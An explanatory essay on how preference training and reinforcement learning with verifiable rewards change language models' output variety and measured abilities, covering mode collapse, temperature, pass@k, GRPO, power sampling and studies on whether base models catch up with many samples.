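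They first asked each version for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The base models chose fairly evenly, with a mild preference for 7. The trained versions preferred 7 strongly, and Llama-Instruct, Meta's own chat version, chose it most of the time. In this test, the base model's favourite stayed the favourite after training, as the formula for familiar text predicts.

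When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the numbers were more evenly distributed, and some of the larger trained versions came closer to equal frequencies than their base model. But they did this by avoiding repeats. Ten random numbers from 0 to 10 contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, but a sequence with no repeats was the most common result for the trained versions. The base models most often produced three repeats, as random sequences do.

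Being predictable is a disadvantage in games. In a version of hide-and-seek, a model chose one of several hiding places while an opponent read its probabilities and searched the most likely one. A model that chose at random would have won about 86 per cent of the rounds. The larger base model won 76 per cent, the version with only supervised fine-tuning won 53 per cent, and the version with the full Tulu training won 33 per cent.

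People compared four-line poems by the larger base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu version, with five poems from each model on each of four topics. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on every topic, but never the most pleasant one, and people liked its poem best on only one topic. Three of Llama-Instruct's five poems about coffee began "Rich aroma fills the air", and the other two began "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". Four topics are a small sample, and the researchers kept generating until they had enough poems of exactly four lines, so the base model's attempts in the wrong form did not count against it.

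West and Potts's experiments show that the models do worse after the later training when someone asks in the ordinary way. This is narrower than their conclusion that the training eroded abilities the base models had. They used one basic wording for each task and did not search for prompts that would bring the variety back. Janus's Python prompt made text-davinci-002's random numbers much more evenly distributed, and a similar prompt might work on these tasks. A chatbot that can run code can also get a random number from a program, which would solve the user's problem but would not be evidence about the model's own probabilities.

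### Why a higher temperature doesn't undo the training

If preference training only raised probabilities to a power, raising the temperature would be an easy remedy. Dividing scores by a temperature $T$ raises the probabilities to the power $1/T$. In the example with four jokes, if each joke were a single token, a temperature of 5 would restore the original 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent exactly. Real jokes have many tokens, and temperature acts on each one separately, so it would reverse the change less exactly, but it should still help.

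Raising the sampling temperature helps very little in practice. When Janus raised the temperature of text-davinci-002 to 1.4, its replies about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense, but they followed the usual pattern until then. Gwern's note *Generative AI mode collapse* adds that this lack of variety makes it less effective to draw many answers and choose the best one.

West and Potts tested this on single random numbers, which avoid most of the complication from long answers. They raised the temperature of each smaller trained version until its probabilities were at least as spread out overall as the base model's. The numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the extra probability had gone to invalid answers. Under the formula, invalid answers should have stayed rare, because their true reward is low. The training must therefore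 have changed the probabilities in a more complicated way than raising them to a power.

This also explains why a prompt can work when raising the temperature does not. A higher temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, whether it leads to a good joke or to nonsense. A request for five different jokes, or for another joke unlike the last, favours only the tokens that lead to jokes. Janus noticed that in text-davinci-002, sensible continuations usually still ranked near the top even when their probabilities had shrunk almost to zero, so the model could still distinguish them from nonsense. Lowering the probability of the most likely token everywhere would not have been a safe way to recover them, because that token is sometimes the second half of a word.

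### Hidden answers and lost proportions

A base model's variety consists of the answers it can give and how often it gives each one. There is good evidence that a model keeps most of these answers after preference training, even if it rarely shows them when sampled. GPT-4o gives new answers when its earlier ones are in its context, and GPT-5.1 names more than a thousand battlefields when given a few random letters.

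It is less certain that they keep the proportions between answers. A model that has become twice as likely to give one answer and half as likely to give another no longer reflects how often people write each, even if it can still give both. Verbalized sampling recovers some of this information. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with their probabilities and averaged ten replies, the result was close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. When asked for just one state, models mostly answered California or Texas. Claude could therefore estimate the proportions fairly well, although a single answer didn't reflect them. Poems are a harder case because nobody can list all the possible ones, and verbalized sampling did not restore 44 per cent of their lost variety.

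Calculating probabilities directly would give a better answer than further sampling. A tester could take 1,000 sensible poems from the base version of Llama 3.1 and calculate each one's probability under the base model and under Tulu 3. If the preference for familiar text is the main cause and the poems are about equally good, plotting the Tulu 3 log-probabilities against the base model's should give close to a straight line with a slope of $\gamma$. If the points are scattered, the training has changed which poems the model favours. The tester could then repeat the calculation with prompts that ask for an unusual poem without revealing anything about a particular one. If a poem regains most of its old probability, the model can still produce it when prompted suitably. Poems that stay improbable under every such prompt are the best candidates for something the training removed.

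## Reasoning models and what many samples show about their base models

Preference training rewards answers that people like. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more likely. Reasoning models, which have had a lot of this training, solve far more problems on the first try than their base models do. Researchers disagree about whether the training gives a model new abilities or makes it reliable at things its base model could already do sometimes.

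In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, often eight. Attempt $i$ then gets the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. If one attempt in eight is right, its weight is 2.6 and training makes it more likely, while the seven wrong ones get about −0.4 each and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A method that learns from the model's own successes seems better suited to strengthening abilities than to creating them.

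### Curves that cross

To find out what a base model can do now and then, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$, but testers don't know $p$. The standard estimate, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021 for computer programs, uses $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, and the number $c$ that are correct:

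$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. If one of ten samples is correct, a random set of five includes it half the time, so the pass@5 estimate is 50 per cent. The simpler formula with $p = 0.1$ gives only 41 per cent, because it assumes the same sample can be drawn more than once. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

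Suppose a trained model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while its base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in the test.

| Samples per problem | 1 | 10 | 35 | 100 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Base model | 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% | 99% |

The trained model is 25 times as likely to be right on the first try, but the base model overtakes it at 35 samples. A reader could not have predicted this from the first column alone, because a base model that always solved the same 2 per cent of problems and no others would also start at 2 per cent and stay there however many samples were drawn.

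### The base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves like these in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, to versions trained with reinforcement learning. They took up to 1,024 samples per problem on six mathematics tests, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models led at small k, but the base models caught up as k grew and usually overtook them. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 samples.

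The trained models also solved few problems that their base models didn't. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a list of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those.

Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through training. The table gives its scores on 821 competition problems held out from training and on MATH500, an easier test.

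| Training steps | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, the model's pass@1 on the competition problems had more than doubled, while its pass@256 had hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. The researchers write that base models "consistently" score higher at large k, which is a little too strong for these results. All six training algorithms they tried gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three also did so on the competition problems.

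They conclude that the base model's abilities limit the trained model's. The exception was a model trained on a stronger model's solutions rather than its own samples, and it beat its base model at every k.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts an answer as correct however the model reached it, so guessing becomes a problem as k grows. On a multiple-choice test with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94 per cent of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would still include the right one 64 per cent of the time. A program that must pass a set of tests is much harder to guess, and the programming results showed the same pattern as the mathematics results.

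Yue and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning behind correct answers was sound. For school-level problems that a model solved in under 5 per cent of its samples, they read every solution with a correct answer. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed the problems that the base model sometimes got right when made to answer without reasoning, which left 18. Of the hardest remaining problems that the base model solved, it had sound reasoning for five out of six, leaving aside an ambiguous case. The trained model had sound reasoning for four out of six.

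These checks make pure guessing an unlikely explanation, though the numbers are small and "sound" is a matter of judgement. The researchers print two correct base-model solutions, which they picked by hand from 2,048 samples. One is for a problem about how many people in a town own all four of a set of items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805, also 100 too low. Its method is correct, so it wasn't guessing, but it reaches the right answer, 73, only because it subtracts one total from the other and the two errors happen to cancel.

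### Better answers without training

A correct answer among 1,024 samples shows that the base model can produce it, but not that the model succeeds reliably. Harding and Sharadin's account of ability requires reliable success in at least some circumstances. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) looked for such circumstances by changing how they sampled from the model, without changing its weights.

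Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually the fourth, so that answers that were already likely become more likely relative to the rest. A low temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose one opening word leads to a single solution with a probability of 40 per cent, and another leads to three solutions with 20 per cent each. With a power of 2, a low temperature gives the first word a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the second $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so it favours the second. Power sampling gives them weights of 0.16 and $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so it favours the first, which leads to the most likely solution.

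This can't be computed for every possible answer, so the method approximates it. It writes part of an answer, picks a random point, and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps either the old or the new version, favoring the one to which the model assigns a higher probability, and repeats this many times as the answer grows. It uses no checker and produces a single answer. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO training on mathematics problems for comparison.

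| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| GRPO training | 74.0% | 56.1% |

Power sampling gave most of the improvement that training gave in mathematics, and a larger improvement than training in programming, which the training hadn't covered. This is better evidence of ability than a high pass@256, because nobody had to pick out the right answer. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

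The apparent benefit of training also depends on the baseline. In the table, it is 24 points over the base model with ordinary sampling, but only 11 over the base model sampled at a low temperature. Yue and colleagues, using their own prompt and settings, measured 34.5 per cent for the same base model on the same test. Compared with that score, the benefit is about 40 points.

Power sampling did less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 with the newer Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Overall, it did no better than taking the most likely token at every step, and with the 8B model it did worse. With the 4B model, it also raised the share of attempts that ended without an answer from 12 to 22 per cent. Reinforcement learning had raised the 4B model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on 120 AIME problems,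 so it must do more than make likely answers more likely.

To find out what else training does, Zhang and colleagues generated text with the base model, but wherever the base and trained models had different likeliest next tokens, they used the trained model's. These substitutions affected about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90 per cent of the improvement from training. Using the base model's likeliest token at the same places recovered only about half.

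The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the improvement from training. This technique would have been familiar to GPT-3's users. Forcing the base model to write "Wait", which the trained model often does before checking its work, cut the score to 4.5 per cent. The trained model had apparently learned when checking was worthwhile, which a fixed rule couldn't reproduce.

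So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution but often went wrong at a few decisions. Whether that counts as having the ability depends on how much those decisions matter, since the borrowed tokens came from a model that had learned to make those decisions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internal states of such models and concluded that training changes the outputs without reshaping how those states represent arithmetic errors.

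### Why training loses rare solutions

The ideal formula for training with a penalty for drifting implies that every correct solution should become more likely. With a $\beta$ of 5, the success rate on a problem that the base model solves 1 per cent of the time would rise to 60 per cent. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains why real training can instead make correct solutions less likely. At a 1 per cent success rate, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no correct solution and so provide no training signal for that problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same weights and makes the outputs less varied, as preference training does in open-ended writing, so the model may lose the rare solution before GRPO samples it.

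Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that these losses hide real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 samples before training. Some of these became solvable early in training, while the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The model can learn from these problems because their method penalises wrong attempts even when all eight are wrong, which GRPO doesn't do.

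But a problem can go from zero successes to one without any training. If the base model's true chance of solving a problem is 0.2 per cent per sample, it will fail all of its first 256 samples 60 per cent of the time. It then has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Yuan and colleagues analyse sampling noise, and their comparison of training methods doesn't depend on these individual problems. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms, though. The method they finally recommend raises pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a difference of three problems out of 30.

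### Longer training and newer models

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it did, with prolonged training producing solutions the base model never reached. Training expanded the model's abilities most where the starting model was weak, according to the summary in *AuXSpec* (2026).

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, of up to 32 billion parameters, with the models they were trained from, using eight samples per problem on physics and mathematics problems. The released models included ProRL v2, which had 3,000 steps of training. The starting models already wrote long reasoning, so they were not raw base models.

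Much of the improvement at tight length limits came from finishing in time, since an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong however good its reasoning. On one set of problems where the trained models did better at a limit of 4,000 tokens, they scored 68 per cent and the starting models scored 44. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80. When both had enough tokens to finish, the trained models were mainly more reliable. After subtracting the reverse cases, problems that a trained model solved but its starting model got wrong in all eight samples added at most 2.1 points on any test.

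Yang then followed up 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting model got 56 more samples on 121 of these and solved 87. For most of the rest, the difference disappeared when both models tried again, or the models' answers differed only in how they were written. Five of the 144 remained solved only by the trained model. Anyone who had stopped at eight samples would have reported many new abilities, and the starting model might still solve some of the last five with more than 64 samples.

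ProRL v2 accounts for two of those five. At its own length limit, it also reliably solved three problems that its starting model had failed in all eight samples, and there were no problems where the reverse was true. This supports *ProRL* somewhat, but doesn't suggest a large effect. Across the recipes Yang tested, the number of training steps barely predicted how many new problems a model solved.

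The best evidence of 2026 for the opposing view comes from a narrower task. *AuXSpec* describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program must do. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 85.7 per cent of the test problems within 256 samples. Reinforcement learning raised this to 96.3 per cent, and the model then did better with eight samples than it had before with 256. It solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved, a difference that chance can't explain.

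This result still doesn't prove that the starting model lacked the ability to solve those 33 problems. By the rule of 3/n, its chance of solving any one of them in a single sample could be as high as about 1.2 per cent, and its gap to the trained model narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256. The result does refute the idea that a starting model always catches up within a few hundred samples. The older pattern still appears with newer models, though. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B had practically the same pass@256 before and after training, 61.6 and 61.4 per cent.

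A little outside help changes the result more clearly. In each of three rounds, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave five models a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond what each could solve, then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while with ordinary reinforcement learning it fell 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions may have taught the models new methods, or only helped them succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

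All of these are open models, and small next to the leading commercial ones, whose base models outsiders can rarely test.

### Many small improvements

Training may also give a model a new ability by making it more reliable at what it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem 12 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step, but before training its samples would almost never have included a full solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* calls this compounding of errors a multiplicative barrier and argues that reinforcement learning overcomes it by improving the model's existing skills.

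A model must also combine the steps, and results conflict on whether reinforcement learning improves this. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. What the model learned through reinforcement learning carried over to larger sets of numbers and to forms of solution that were not in the training data. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 per cent. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy was still near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

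*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. Its models trained on chains of three to five short algebra problems. They improved a lot if earlier examples had included chains of two. Otherwise they didn't improve at all, even though they could do the separate parts. This is consistent with the training needing an occasional success to build on. A 4-billion-parameter model that already solves 40 per cent of chains has many successes to build on.

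### When a rare success is enough

Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large number of samples (k), even random tokens would include a correct solution. A claim that a base model "can" solve a problem therefore needs to include the number of samples allowed, and the right number depends on what the claim is for.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right. Only pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct, matters to them, so a model that is right once in a thousand tries is useless to them. Asking many times and taking the most common answer can miss a correct answer that appears less often. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's base model had a correct answer among 16 samples for 37 per cent of problems, but Zhang and colleagues found that its most frequent answer was correct for only 17 per cent.

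A low success rate can still be useful if a program can reliably check each attempt, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language or code with good tests. A success rate of 1 per cent gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one solution within 256 attempts. Lower rates require much more computation. At one success in 100,000 attempts, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, a solution takes about a billion tokens on average, which might be worthwhile for a famous theorem but not for homework.

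Developers choosing a base model for further training also care about rare successes, because GRPO needs some to start from. The report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes using pass@k with many samples to test base models on hard problems, where correct attempts can be infrequent. Only a narrow range of success rates is useful to these developers. Training will probably reinforce a solution that turns up once in eight attempts, but one that turns up once in 10,000 will almost never appear in a group of attempts that GRPO samples.

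In security testing, rare successes can matter more than the average. An attacker trying to break into a computer can make thousands of attempts and will know when one works, so a tester who reports only pass@1 may badly understate the danger. But if each attempt risks setting off an alarm, the attacker needs a model that succeeds early, and pass@1 is the better measure.
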